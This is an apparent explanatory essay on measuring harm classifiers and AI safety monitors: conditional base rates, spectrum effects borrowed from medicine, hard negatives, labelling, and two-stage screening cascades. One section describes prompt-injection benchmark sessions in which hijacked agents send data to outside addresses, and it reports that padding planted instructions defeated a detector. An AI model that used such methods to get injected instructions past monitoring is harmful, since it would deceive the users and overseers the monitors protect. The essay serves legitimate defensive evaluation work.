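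Forensic scientists have a rougher rule for evidence that may overlap. *Honey authenticity*, an article on testing for adulterated honey, suggests that a cautious analyst can count the likelihood ratio of only one of two strongly correlated findings. This works when both findings point the same way, because leaving one out can only understate the case. Here the topic points towards harm and the negative verdict points away from it. The estimate is 1.57% without the verdict and 0.002% without the topic. A company mainly concerned about missed harm would leave out the verdict until it had measured the classifier in S.

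The difference between 0.32% and 0.53% can change a decision. Suppose again that catching a harmful conversation prevents $20,000 of damage, but that a proper investigation now costs $80. Investigating an unflagged conversation in S prevents about $106 of damage on average, so it is worth doing. The reviewer who counted the topic twice would estimate $64 and decide not to investigate.

### A detector that recognises only the topic

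Suppose the company replaces the classifier with a simple topic detector, which flags every conversation in S and nothing else. It flags all 80 harmful conversations there, so its recall over all traffic is 80%. It also flags 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless conversations, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. An evaluator who looked only at overall figures would prefer it to the classifier.

| | Classifier | Topic detector |
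|---|---:|---:|
| Recall, all traffic | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate, all traffic | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| Precision, all traffic | 0.79% | 1.57% |
| Residual risk, all traffic | 0.00202% | 0.00201% |
| Recall in S | 80% | 100% |
| False-positive rate in S | 40% | 100% |
| Precision in S | 3.1% | 1.57% |

The detector is at least as good as the classifier on every measure over all traffic. But it flags every conversation in S, so its positive likelihood ratio there is 1 and its precision equals the conditional base rate. Its residual risk in S is undefined because it gives no negative verdicts there. A reviewer who already knows that a conversation touches a dangerous topic learns nothing from the detector. The classifier does divide S, into 2,064 conversations with a 3.1% chance of harm and 3,016 with a 0.53% chance.

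The detector is good at finding the 5,080 conversations that deserve a closer look, and a company might well use it for that. But it cannot tell a novelist's question about poison from a poisoner's. Recall and false-positive rates over all traffic do not separate these two abilities, because almost all harmless conversations are on other topics, and a detector that only recognizes the topic clears them easily.

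*The effect of host factors on discriminatory performance of a transcriptomic signature* makes a similar distinction for a blood test that predicts tuberculosis. A risk score that combines a test with patients' other characteristics can perform well even if the test is poor, as long as the other characteristics are good predictors. Adjusting for those characteristics instead measures how well the test distinguishes between patients who share them. Evaluating a classifier within S is a simple form of this adjustment, with one binary characteristic.

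Many real classifiers will fall between these extremes, relying partly on the topic and partly on other information. Error rates in S show how useful that other information is to a reviewer who can already see the topic, but not how the classifier reaches its verdicts. If the false-positive rate in S is high, the classifier may be responding to the topic itself or to wording that usually comes with it, and error rates in S alone are not enough to determine which.

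### Conditions for a valid suspicious set

All of this assumes that the company chose S properly. Three conditions follow from the derivation and from what an evaluator must estimate.

The evaluator should define S before seeing any results, because otherwise it is easy to find a definition that makes the classifier look good. Suppose the classifier's true recall is 80% under every definition, and an evaluator tries 20 definitions, each on a separate batch of 20 harmful cases. The chance that at least one batch shows a recall of 95% or higher is about 76%. If the evaluator reports only that batch, the high recall is due to chance. A critic could search for an unusually bad batch in the same way.

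Membership of S must also not depend on the true label or on the verdict under test, so whoever sorts conversations into S must not know which are harmful or which the classifier flagged. S and harm should still be correlated, since a warning sign is useful only if it is more common in harmful cases. If the company went through S afterwards and removed half of the harmless conversations because they had turned out to be harmless, the base rate would rise from 1.57% to 3.1%. Nobody could apply that rate to a new conversation without already knowing whether it belonged among those removed. Scoring forecasts only on occasions when the event happened causes a related problem.

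Letting the verdict influence membership is an easier mistake to make by accident. Suppose that reviewers add every conversation the classifier flags to S because they consider a flag suspicious in itself. The enlarged set holds 96 harmful and 12,999 harmless conversations. The unflagged conversations are the same 3,016 as before, with the same residual risk of 0.53%. But the base rate has fallen to 0.73%, and the negative likelihood ratio has risen from 0.33 to 0.72, which makes a negative verdict look almost uninformative. Because the reviewers added only flagged conversations, the share of negative verdicts among harmless cases has dropped from 60% to 23% through selection alone. A company can still use flags to decide which conversations people read if it keeps that list separate from the set it uses to measure the classifier.

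Finally, S must contain enough checked cases to estimate the rates. The uncertainty in recall depends on the number of harmful cases, not the number of harmless ones. If the 80 harmful conversations in S are a sample of those that will arrive in future, a recall of 64 in 80 has a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 87%. The residual risk in S could then be about 0.34% to 0.79%. The double-counted figure of 0.32% is only just outside this range, so even 80 harmful cases are barely enough to show the error for negative verdicts. For flags, the 5,000 harmless cases in S are easily enough to show it, because double counting implies 50 false alarms and the classifier produced 2,000.

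Topic is only one possible warning sign. How an evaluator should choose hard negatives, and how closely they should resemble harmful cases, depends on the system under test.

### How narrow should the set be?

S includes some conversations that mention a dangerous topic in passing and others that ask for quantities and suppliers. A reviewer looking at one of the latter could fairly object that 0.53% is as misleading for that conversation as 0.002% was for S. A narrower set would give a much more relevant base rate but a less precise estimate of recall. Suppose that 50 conversations in S ask for quantities and that 5 of them are harmful. The base rate is now 10%, but if the classifier flags 4 of the 5, the 95% confidence interval for its recall runs from about 38% to 96%.

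This is the reference class problem again. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed the best-known rule for it: use the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. The rule explains why the reviewer should prefer S to all traffic, and why it may be better to stop at S than to narrow further to the 50. It does not specify how reliable the statistics must be, which again depends on the decision.

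The rule also doesn't always pick out a single class. For example, a conversation about a listed poison might come from the account of a university toxicology laboratory. The base rate in S is 1.57%, but among conversations from such laboratories it might be 1 in 100,000, which is lower by a factor of more than 1,000. Neither class contains the other, and each has plenty of data. The right class to use would be the conversations that belong to both, but the company has checked only 12 of these. It found none harmful, which by itself is compatible with a rate as high as 22%.

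Hajek argues that the problem affects other leading interpretations of probability, not just the one that defines it as frequency. His answer is to treat conditional probability as basic, so that a probability is always a probability given something. On this view, a conversation can have a 1.57% chance of harm given its topic and a 0.001% chance given its sender without contradiction. He concedes that this leaves open the practical question of which condition should guide a decision. Devanesan makes a similar point about medicine in reply to Jonathan Fuller, who proposed that doctors treat probabilities for individual patients as degrees of belief. Devanesan objects that a doctor must still decide which objective considerations bear on the judgement, so calling the probabilities degrees of belief does not solve the problem.

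If two ways of estimating risk disagree about many conversations, a company that screens millions of them can check a sample to see which estimate is closer. A doctor with a single unusual patient can't do this. For the laboratory accounts, the company could review a few hundred of their conversations about poisons. This would establish the rate for that group, though the conversations would still differ in ways the rate doesn't reflect.

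### Harm outside the set

The main limit of evaluating a classifier inside S is that it doesn't measure performance on the harmful conversations outside S, which are 20 of the 100. The classifier in the example flags 16 of those 20, so its recall over all traffic is 80%. A classifier with the same results in S would have a recall of 64% if it flagged none of the 20, and 84% if it flagged all of them.

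Calculating even this range requires knowing how many harmful conversations are outside S. An evaluator who has checked only S knows of 80 harmful conversations but not how many others there are. If there were 2,000 outside S and the classifier missed them all, its recall over all traffic would be 3%, but every figure measured in S would stay the same.

The classifier may perform worse outside S for two reasons. A person who knows which topics attract attention can use a code word or split a request into innocent-looking parts, so the harmful conversations in S may over-represent careless users. The classifier may also depend on the signs that define S. *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes this effect for two tests that tend to agree, where the second test is more sensitive among patients who tested positive on the first than among those who tested negative. The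 version of the classifier that flags 72 of the 80 harmful conversations in S shows the same pattern. Its recall is 90% in S, where the company has looked, but its recall over all traffic is still 80%, so it can flag only 8 of the 20 harmful conversations outside S, a recall of 40%.

Extending S to more topics would include some of the 20, but it would also add harmless conversations and lower the conditional base rate. If S kept expanding, it would eventually include all traffic. Learning about harm that shows no known warning sign requires sampling conversations from outside S, where only about one in 50,000 is harmful.

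## Choosing the cases a classifier is tested on

Medical tests sometimes look excellent when researchers introduce them and later prove worthless in practice. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, reviewed a series of studies to find out why, and identified two main problems. The first was that studies included too narrow a range of patients. Comparing obviously ill patients with healthy people makes a test look better both at ruling a disease in and at ruling it out. The second was that the diagnosis was not independent of the test. A doctor who already knows the test result may let it influence the diagnosis, so that the two agree more often than they should. They thought that avoiding these problems might have prevented the early optimism about two tests, a blood marker for cancer and a dye test for bacterial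 infection.

Usher-Smith and colleagues explain that a test's error rates depend on how many people in the study are close to the diagnostic threshold. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting blood glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L, and measurement error can easily put someone whose true level is 6.9 on the wrong side of that threshold but will almost never do so for someone at 4. Similarly, a pregnancy test would look better in an antenatal clinic than in the wider community, which includes women in the earliest weeks of pregnancy. They prefer the term "spectrum effect" to the older "spectrum bias" because test performance naturally varies between groups.

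They illustrate the consequences with an invented test for bacterial infection. One study compares 40 infected patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with 60 patients from its orthopaedic clinic, and finds a sensitivity and specificity of 97% each. A second study, in the general population, finds a sensitivity of 72% and a specificity of 92%. If 10% of a doctor's patients with the relevant symptoms have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first study's figures and 50% by the second's. Both calculations use the correct base rate, so correcting for rarity does not remove the spectrum effect.

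### How large is the effect?

Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2006) estimated the size of this effect from 487 studies in 31 meta-analyses. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the positive likelihood ratio divided by the negative likelihood ratio. The company's classifier in the earlier examples, with a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, has a diagnostic odds ratio of about 396. In studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls, the ratio was 4.9 times as high as in studies of ordinary groups of patients.

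The 95% confidence interval for that factor runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are consistent with such designs making no difference. Only five studies in two meta-analyses used the design. The overestimate was severe for a laboratory test for certain bacterial infections and much smaller for a questionnaire about alcohol. The invented example above implies a factor of about 35, which is near the top of the interval and should not be taken as typical.

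In a more recent meta-analysis, *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, leaving out the four studies that had enrolled people nobody suspected of having the disease did not materially change the overall results, although only five studies remained. The effect of enrolling such people seems to vary so much between tests that an evaluator cannot apply a standard correction.

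### Testing detectors of hijacked agents

People who evaluate AI monitors also choose which cases to include. In October 2026, Abbasi and colleagues examined what this choice means for detectors of hijacked agents. Of the eleven earlier evaluations they audited, six reported no test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one tested the detector against attackers who adapt to it. They found the eleven through targeted searches, which may have missed others.

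Abbasi and colleagues ran their own tests on a benchmark from Pinjari and Saint-Germain's *AgentDrift* (2026). Its 12,536 synthetic agent sessions, all written by the language model Llama 3.3 70B, cover e-mail, banking, web browsing, coding and medicine. They consist of 5,536 successful attacks, 4,000 plainly harmless sessions, 1,500 hard negatives and 1,500 failed attacks, in which the agent reads a planted instruction and refuses it. Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors on 70% of the sessions. Their main test set held 831 attacks, 600 plainly harmless sessions and 225 hard negatives, and they scored failed attacks separately.

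They compared several kinds of detector:

- Two were logistic regressions, simple statistical models that add up weighted features. One used ten features of the agent's behaviour, such as the number of steps and the share of calls that change something. The other also counted which tools the agent called.
- A small recurrent neural network read the tools in the order the agent called them.
- A text classifier used the frequencies of words and word pairs in the whole record, including any planted instructions.
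- AlignmentCheck, a monitor released by Meta, asks a language model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. It sees the agent's actions but not the text that the tools return.

Each trained detector uses a threshold set to flag 80% of the attacks in the training data. The table's AlignmentCheck results use Llama 3.3 70B and the monitor's own decision rule. Precision is calculated assuming that 2% of sessions are attacks.

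| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Logistic regression, behaviour | 0.830 | 79.5% | 28.4% | 5.4% |
| Logistic regression, behaviour and tools | 0.879 | 77.1% | 19.2% | 7.6% |
| Recurrent network | 0.936 | 68.2% | 4.5% | 23.8% |
| AlignmentCheck | 0.856 | 84.7% | 22.1% | 7.3% |
| Word frequencies | 0.999 | 76.3% | 0 of 825 | at least 77% |

The 2% figure is an assumption, since nobody has measured how often attackers hijack agents in ordinary use. Most of the detectors are also simple ones that the researchers built, so the results do not show how well the products and prototypes in the audit would perform.

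### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC, in the table's second column, is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A detector gives each case a score, and the curve plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Researchers like the measure because it does not depend on the threshold or the base rate.

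AUROC compares one harmful case with one harmless case, so a value of 0.879 sounds good even when harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones. If 2% of sessions are attacks, 1,000 sessions contain 20 attacks and 980 harmless sessions. On average, about 12% of the harmless sessions, or 119, score higher than a given attack. An analyst who works down the list from the highest score will go through many harmless sessions before finding most of the attacks.

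AUROC also gives equal weight to every part of the false-positive range. Thresholds that flag fewer than 1% of harmless cases cover a hundredth of the curve's width, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the area. When harm is rare, these may be the only thresholds a company can use in practice.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly in usefulness. Suppose detector A scores half of the harmful cases above every harmless one and gives the other half random scores. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Detector B scatters the harmful cases at random among the higher-scoring half of the harmless ones. Each harmful case then outranks three quarters of the harmless cases on average, so B's AUROC is also 0.75. At a threshold that flags 1% of harmless cases, A finds 50.5% of the harmful cases and B finds 2%. If 2% of cases are harmful, A's precision is about 51% and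 B's is about 4%.

An evaluator can show this difference by reporting recall at stated false-positive rates, such as 1% and 0.1%. Measuring such low rates requires many harmless cases. With 825 of them, a single false alarm gives a rate of 0.12%. The word-frequency detector raised no false alarms, but its actual false-positive rate could be about 0.4%. At an attack rate of 0.1%, its precision could then be as low as about 15%.

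### How the mix of harmless cases changes precision

The logistic regression with tools flags hard negatives more than three times as often as plainly harmless sessions. If every harmless session were a hard negative, its false-positive rate would be 38.7%, and the formula for precision would give:

precision = (0.02 × 0.771) ÷ (0.02 × 0.771 + 0.98 × 0.387) = 0.01542 ÷ 0.39468 ≈ 0.039

Precision would be three times as high if the negatives were all plainly harmless sessions. Replacing all of those sessions with hard negatives therefore lowers precision as much as cutting the attack rate from 2% to about 0.6% would.

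AUROC does not depend on the base rate, but it is also subject to the spectrum effect. It changes with the mix of cases because the harmless case in each comparison is drawn at random from those the designer included.

### Building hard negatives and difficult positives

A good hard negative resembles a harmful case as closely as possible but lacks the feature that makes that case harmful. Pinjari and Saint-Germain give examples of an attack and a hard negative. In the attack, a user asks a banking agent to check the fees on a loan. The fee lookup returns a fake policy with instructions to send sensitive information to an "audit" address outside the bank, and the agent adds that address as a payee. In the hard negative, an e-mail thread includes a request to forward a document to the company's own audit address, and the agent's summary mentions a $5,000 payment to a vendor. The wording is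 similar, but every recipient works at the user's company and every action matches the user's request.

Matching the topic in this way exposes a detector that recognises only the topic, because it would flag both sessions. But designers can overdo the matching. Pinjari and Saint-Germain found at least one suspicious keyword, such as "audit" or "transfer", in 71.0% of attacks, 23.9% of plainly harmless sessions and 97.3% of hard negatives. A keyword is therefore evidence of an attack when the alternative is a plainly harmless session (a likelihood ratio of about 3), but slight evidence of a harmless session when the alternative is a hard negative (a ratio of 0.73). A detector trained on many such hard negatives could learn to treat alarming words as evidence that a session is harmless. A better match would make the keywords about equally common in attacks and hard negatives.

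The designer also needs to match harmful and harmless cases on features that have nothing to do with harm. The word-frequency detector's AUROC of 0.999 seems to come largely from the way the language model wrote the sessions. Abbasi and colleagues found that "2026" appeared in 74.2% of plainly harmless training sessions, 4.6% of attacks and none of the hard negatives. Pinjari and Saint-Germain also built a lookup table that guessed whether a session was harmful from the user's name, company and contacts, with no information about what the agent did. It was right 86.1% of the time, compared with 55.8% for calling every session harmless.

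Testing on data from another source can reveal such shortcuts. Abbasi and colleagues applied their trained detectors to recorded runs from AgentDojo, another benchmark of planted instructions. The word-frequency detector's AUROC fell to 0.520, and none of the others trained on the synthetic sessions did better than chance. AlignmentCheck, which they had not trained on either benchmark, reached 0.930, although Meta had previously evaluated it on AgentDojo. At a 2% attack rate, its precision on AgentDojo would still be only 9.6%. The benchmarks differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, so the experiment cannot identify which difference caused the trained detectors to fail.

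Difficult positives matter for recall in the same way. In some of the synthetic attacks, the full hijacks, the agent obeys the attacker until the end of the session. In others it follows the attacker for one or two steps and then recovers, or slips one harmful action into its normal work. A simple baseline by Pinjari and Saint-Germain caught 88.0% of the full hijacks, 23.1% of the delayed ones and only 8.2% of the partial ones. Its overall recall was 55.4%, but would have been 88.0% if the benchmark had contained only full hijacks.

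An evaluator can also make positives harder to detect by changing something the attacker controls. Abbasi and colleagues added 1,200 characters of padding to the text that carried each planted instruction. Recall for the logistic regression with tools fell from 77.1% to 3.3%, because the classifier had relied on the length of the text that tools return. They did not test whether the padded instructions would still hijack an agent.

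Near misses also require a decision about what counts as harm. A failed attack contains a real malicious instruction, but the agent does nothing wrong. A company that wants to undo damage would count it as harmless, while one that wants to find attackers would count it as a positive. The logistic regression with tools flagged 21.8% of failed attacks, and this decision determines whether those flags are false alarms or useful detections.

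### Who supplies the labels?

A careless labeller is most likely to get hard cases wrong. Pinjari and Saint-Germain had the language model that wrote the sessions also review them. It rejected 1,494 of the 1,500 hard negatives, typically because they contained suspicious content. If the researchers had used its judgements as labels, nearly every hard negative would have been labelled an attack, and a keyword detector would have appeared to perform very well.

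They kept the labels they had specified when generating each session, and a hand check of 1,200 sessions found 99.6% of the labels correct. This is reassuring, but the labels were visible during the check. A stricter check would hide both the intended label and the classifier's output from reviewers and measure how often the reviewers agree.

The medical evidence on how much accuracy estimates rise when labels are not independent of the test is weak. Rutjes and colleagues found that diagnostic odds ratios were 1.4 times as high when the test result formed part of the final diagnosis, but the confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 2.8. For studies without double-blind reading, the ratios were 1.1 times as high, with an interval from 0.8 to 1.6. The case for independent labels therefore rests mainly on the mechanism that Ransohoff and Feinstein described. It is easy to recognise when one language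 model grades cases for another, because both may respond to the same alarming words.

### When the tested classifier picks the cases

The quickest way to collect hard negatives is to save the false alarms of the classifier under test. These are sensible training examples, but using them as test cases makes comparisons between classifiers unfair.

Suppose classifiers A and B each flag 40% of harmless conversations about dangerous topics, and their mistakes are independent. If an evaluator collects A's false alarms and tests both classifiers on them, A flags 100% of the set and B flags 40%. B looks far better on this test, but replacing A with B would not reduce false alarms, because both classifiers flag harmless conversations at the same rate.

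Pooling the false alarms of both classifiers treats A and B equally. The pool contains the 64% of harmless conversations that at least one of them flags, and each flags 62.5% of it. But a third classifier, C, which is no better than A or B and whose mistakes are independent of theirs, would flag only 40% of the pool and appear to beat both. The evaluator can avoid this problem by choosing cases by topic or another sign fixed in advance.

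Choosing harmful cases raises the same difficulty. If a company knows only about the harmful conversations that A flagged, A's recall on them is 100%, no matter how many others A missed. If the company instead collects only cases that A missed and other people reported, A's recall is zero.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a published test set that the company chose for its difficulty. The set covers sensitive conversations, and OpenAI used it to compare the 15 August and 3 October 2025 versions of ChatGPT's default model. A grading model checks each reply for content that OpenAI's policies disallow, and the score is the share of replies that pass. The score rose from 0.273 to 0.926 on new tests involving possible delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 0.507 to 0.976 on tests of unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

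OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models did not handle ideally, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. The August model's score of 0.273 therefore does not mean that it gave unacceptable replies in nearly three quarters of all such conversations. The tests are still useful because a developer cannot compare two models on cases that both handle perfectly.

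The improvement may also be smaller than the scores suggest. If the August model was one of those whose failures supplied the cases, it was at the same disadvantage as classifier A. Failing replies fell by 90% on the mental health tests and by 95% on the emotional dependence tests, while OpenAI estimates a 65% to 80% reduction in responses that fall short of its desired behaviour. These figures measure different things, so the gap is only weak evidence that selection exaggerated the gain.

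### Are hard cases unfair to the classifier?

A developer could fairly object that a test set full of near misses makes a good classifier look bad. Some evidence from medicine supports this. Rutjes and colleagues found that the diagnostic odds ratio was 0.5 times as high (interval 0.3 to 0.9) in studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test as in studies that chose patients by their symptoms. They suggest that doctors may treat the most obvious cases without the test and never refer the least likely ones, so the patients they do refer are the uncertain cases.

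However, hard negatives barely raised the false-alarm rate of the simple baseline by Pinjari and Saint-Germain, which flagged 11.6% of them and 10.5% of plainly harmless sessions. One of its features is whether the agent sent something to a recipient outside the user's organisation, which distinguishes many attacks from the hard negatives. The baseline is not a good detector overall, because it missed nearly half of the attacks, but it shows that similar wording alone does not have to cause false alarms.

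The objection is justified if someone presents the error rate on hard cases as the rate for all traffic. The remedy is to report the rate for each subgroup along with the subgroup's share of traffic. The overall false-positive rate is then the sum of each subgroup's rate multiplied by its share of harmless cases. For the logistic regression with tools, again assuming that 2% of sessions are attacks, the results would be:

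| Hard negatives as a share of harmless sessions | Overall false-positive rate | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 12% | 11.7% |
| 1% | 12% | 11.5% |
| 5% | 13% | 10.7% |
| 27% (the test set) | 19% | 7.6% |
| 100% | 39% | 3.9% |

If hard negatives made up 1% of a company's harmless sessions, the test set's precision of 7.6% would be too low to use for planning how many analysts to hire. The 38.7% false-positive rate on hard negatives would still matter to an analyst looking at a session that resembles an attack. Overall recall is likewise a weighted average, with each type of attack weighted by its share of all attacks. Those shares are harder to estimate, because attacks are rare and the subtle ones are the most likely to go unnoticed.

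Medical guidance recommends reporting much of the same information. Catalog of Bias' *Spectrum bias* advises researchers to recruit patients consecutively if possible, and otherwise to state the mix of cases. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the false-positive rate for each class of harmless case and the recall for each type of attack. The report should also give the number of cases in each subgroup, since it affects how precise these rates are. With 225 hard negatives, the 95% confidence interval around 38.7% runs from about 32% to 45%.

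Results for a subgroup can describe ordinary traffic only if the tested cases resemble the real cases in that subgroup. Hard negatives that a company samples from its own conversations can meet this condition. Cases that a designer wrote, or picked because earlier models had failed on them, represent no known share of traffic, so an evaluator cannot reweight their error rates to get rates for all traffic. The evaluator can still use these cases to find weaknesses and, if none of the tested classifiers was used to choose them, to compare classifiers.

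## Screening harmful requests in two stages

A company's best classifier is often too expensive to run on every conversation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, note that monitoring all traffic with a language model as capable as the one that serves users could double the cost of the service. A two-stage system avoids most of that cost. A cheap first stage checks every conversation, drops those that look harmless, and sends the rest to a more expensive second stage, which can be a larger model or a person. Many false alarms are acceptable in the first stage because a flag leads to a second check rather than a refusal.

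Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Viola and Jones (2001), in *Robust Real-time Object Detection*, used one to find faces in photographs. One of their test sets had 507 faces among 75 million image regions, a base rate of about 1 in 148,000. Their cascade has 32 classifiers with over 80,000 operations in total, but the average region took only 270 processor instructions because the early classifiers rejected most regions. They describe a first classifier of 20 operations that misses fewer than 1% of the faces and sends 40% of the regions without a face to the next stage. They call the miss rate the key measure of such a filter, because later stages can't recover a face that it rejects.

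The first stage also determines the second stage's reference distribution. Suppose the company in the running example uses the topic detector as its first stage and the classifier as its second. The classifier then runs only on the 5,080 conversations in the suspicious set S, where the base rate is 1.57%, so its relevant error rates are those in S.

### Combining the two stages

A harmful conversation gets a final flag only if the first stage passes it on and the second stage then flags it. By the rule for conditional probabilities:

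end-to-end recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall among the harmful cases passed on

The topic detector passes on 80 of the 100 harmful conversations, and the classifier flags 64 of those 80. End-to-end recall is therefore 80% × 80%, or 64%. Of the 36 misses, 20 never reach the classifier, so even a perfect classifier would raise recall only to 80%. If a cascade had 32 stages and each kept 99% of the harmful cases that reached it, the cascade would keep only 72% overall.

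In return, false flags fall from 9,999 with the classifier alone to 2,000, and precision rises from 0.79% to 3.1%. But the company could also have cut false flags by making the classifier's threshold stricter. A fair comparison would set that threshold so the classifier alone also raised 2,000 false flags. If the classifier alone still caught more than 64 harmful conversations, the first stage would be saving money but reducing detection.

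Some cascades let the first stage flag obvious cases itself. Kramár and colleagues give their first stage two thresholds and send a prompt to the second stage only if its score falls between them. Recall is then the share of harmful cases that the first stage flags outright, plus the share it passes on multiplied by the second stage's recall on those cases. If the first stage flagged 30 of 100 harmful conversations outright and passed on 50, and the second stage flagged 40 of those 50, recall would be 70%.

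### When both stages miss the same cases

Suppose an evaluator tests the topic detector and the classifier separately over all traffic and finds a recall of 80% for each. Multiplying them gives 64%, which is correct here only because the classifier's recall is the same inside and outside S. The version of the classifier that flags 72 of the 80 harmful conversations in S and 8 of the 20 outside it also has an overall recall of 80%, but in the cascade it would catch 72 of the 100. If both stages missed exactly the same 20 conversations, the cascade would catch 80, and if they had no misses in common, it would catch 60. From the two separate recalls alone, the evaluator can conclude only that the cascade catches between 60 and 80 of the 100.

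Shared misses make the cascade's recall higher than the product of the two stages' recalls, because the first stage drops conversations that the second would have missed anyway. Shared misses lower recall if the company instead runs both classifiers on every conversation and acts when either one raises a flag. Recall would then be 96% if the classifiers' misses were independent, but only 80% if they missed the same cases.

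Multiplying can be far more misleading for false flags. The topic detector flags 0.5% of harmless conversations and the classifier flags 1%. Multiplying these rates gives 0.005%, or 50 false flags in a million conversations, but the cascade produces 2,000 because harmless conversations about dangerous topics tend to set off both stages.

Kramár and colleagues measured how much a capable classifier's false-positive rate can depend on its inputs. They prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. It wrongly flagged 0.3% of ordinary coding prompts and 14.09% of hard negatives, such as a request to explain how a well-known data breach happened. If a first stage passed on mostly security questions, this classifier's false-positive rate would be much closer to 14% than to 0.3%.

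### Activation probes as a first stage

A language model turns each piece of text it processes into long lists of numbers, called activations. An activation probe is a small classifier trained on those numbers. The model already computes the activations to produce its reply, so the probe adds almost no extra computation.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested this idea at Anthropic in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025). They trained detectors on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to obtain information about biological weapons. Their harmful test cases were about 4,000 disguised versions of a fixed set of dangerous questions and 2,500 prompts from red-teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. An existing classifier had selected those 2,500 because it judged the model's replies harmful, so the test excludes any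 harmful replies it missed. The harmless test cases included many that looked dangerous.

The baselines were separate classifiers built from smaller models, costing 0.6% to 25% as much to run as the largest model. Most of the costs below are illustrative because Anthropic keeps the largest model's design confidential.

| Detector | Cost relative to the largest model | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
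|---|---:|---|
| Probe on the average of all activations | 0.1% | Below the one costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | Between those costing 2% and 9% |
| Largest model with one retrained layer | 4.25% | Close to the one costing 25% |

The first probe does badly on long prompts because a short dangerous passage hardly affects the average. The moving-average probe scores each piece of text in turn, smooths the scores and keeps the highest smoothed score.

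The study compares detectors by the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate, with the false-positive rate on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. The range from 0.1% to 1% therefore counts as much as the range from 1% to 10%. The researchers summarised performance over the whole range because they thought recall at a single false-positive rate would be too noisy.

They then used each detector as the first stage, with a classifier built from the largest model as the second. With *f* for the share of harmless cases that the first stage passes on, they calculate:

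total cost = first-stage cost + *f* × second-stage cost

The moving-average probe and the retrained layer both cut compute by more than a factor of ten without a significant loss of performance. The probe uses 0.1% of the original compute and harmful prompts are too rare to affect the total, so it must have passed on less than 9.9% of harmless prompts. With a 5% budget, the probe could pass on 4.9% of them, but the retrained layer could pass on only 0.75% because it uses 4.25% itself. The probe was the better first stage at such low budgets.

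Some of the cascades slightly outperformed the largest classifier alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues think this happened because the two stages made different mistakes, so a lenient first stage removed more of the second stage's false alarms than of its correct flags. They warn that the gain may disappear when people adapt to the system. They did not test this; the red-teamers had written their prompts against other classifiers.

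### Probes for high-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked for a broader category: conversations in which a model's answer could lead to significant harm. A request for medical advice can qualify even if the user means well. They trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, using synthetic conversations written by GPT-4o, and tested them on 6,461 examples from six other datasets.

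At a false-positive rate of 1%, the researchers' best probe detected 43% of high-stakes cases, compared with 55% for the best language-model baseline. The probe used roughly a million times less compute than baselines of similar overall performance, not counting the compute needed to produce the activations. The researchers conclude that neither probes nor most baselines could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. They suggest using probes as a first stage at a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%, where recall is much higher. But the second stage would still process 20% to 40% of ordinary traffic, so the probe would reduce total compute by at most a factor of five.

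The test sets were also easier than real traffic. The researchers had GPT-4o label the examples, discarded those it marked as ambiguous, and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes cases. With that mix, the probe's precision at a 1% false-positive rate is about 98%. If 1% of real conversations were high-stakes, precision would be 30%, even with the ambiguous cases still excluded.

The equal mix also affects how their cascade chooses cases for the second stage. It passes on the cases whose probe scores are closest to the median and averages the two stages' scores for them. When half of the cases are high-stakes, the median lies near the boundary between the two groups, so these are the uncertain cases. One fine-tuned model performed as well when it read only the 40% closest to the median as when it read everything. But in traffic where one conversation in 10,000 is harmful, the median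 conversation is an ordinary harmless one, and the harmful ones should score near the top. A second stage that read the middle 10% would probably miss almost all of them, so a company would need to choose cases by a high score instead.

Kramár and colleagues chose their thresholds on a separate validation set instead of relying on the median, and weighted a false alarm on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Sending about 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a slightly lower weighted error than the probe or Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of Flash's cost. The error bars overlap widely, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. Google has since deployed probes of this kind in Gemini.

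### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers learn from synthetic examples that a language model writes according to a list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues, describes the first version, which increased compute use by 23.7%. On 5,000 random conversations from Claude's website, the refusal rate rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Anthropic says this increase was not statistically significant.

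*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares four later systems. One is an updated version of the original design. Another, the exchange classifier, reads each reply together with the prompt instead of judging the two separately. The last two are cascades whose second stage is also an exchange classifier.

| System | Relative computing cost | Traffic passed to second stage | Production queries refused |
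|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Updated original design | 100 | – | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | – | 0.038% |
| Cascade, small classifier first | 27.8 | about 10% | 0.036% |
| Cascade, probe first | 3.5 | about 5.5% | 0.050% |

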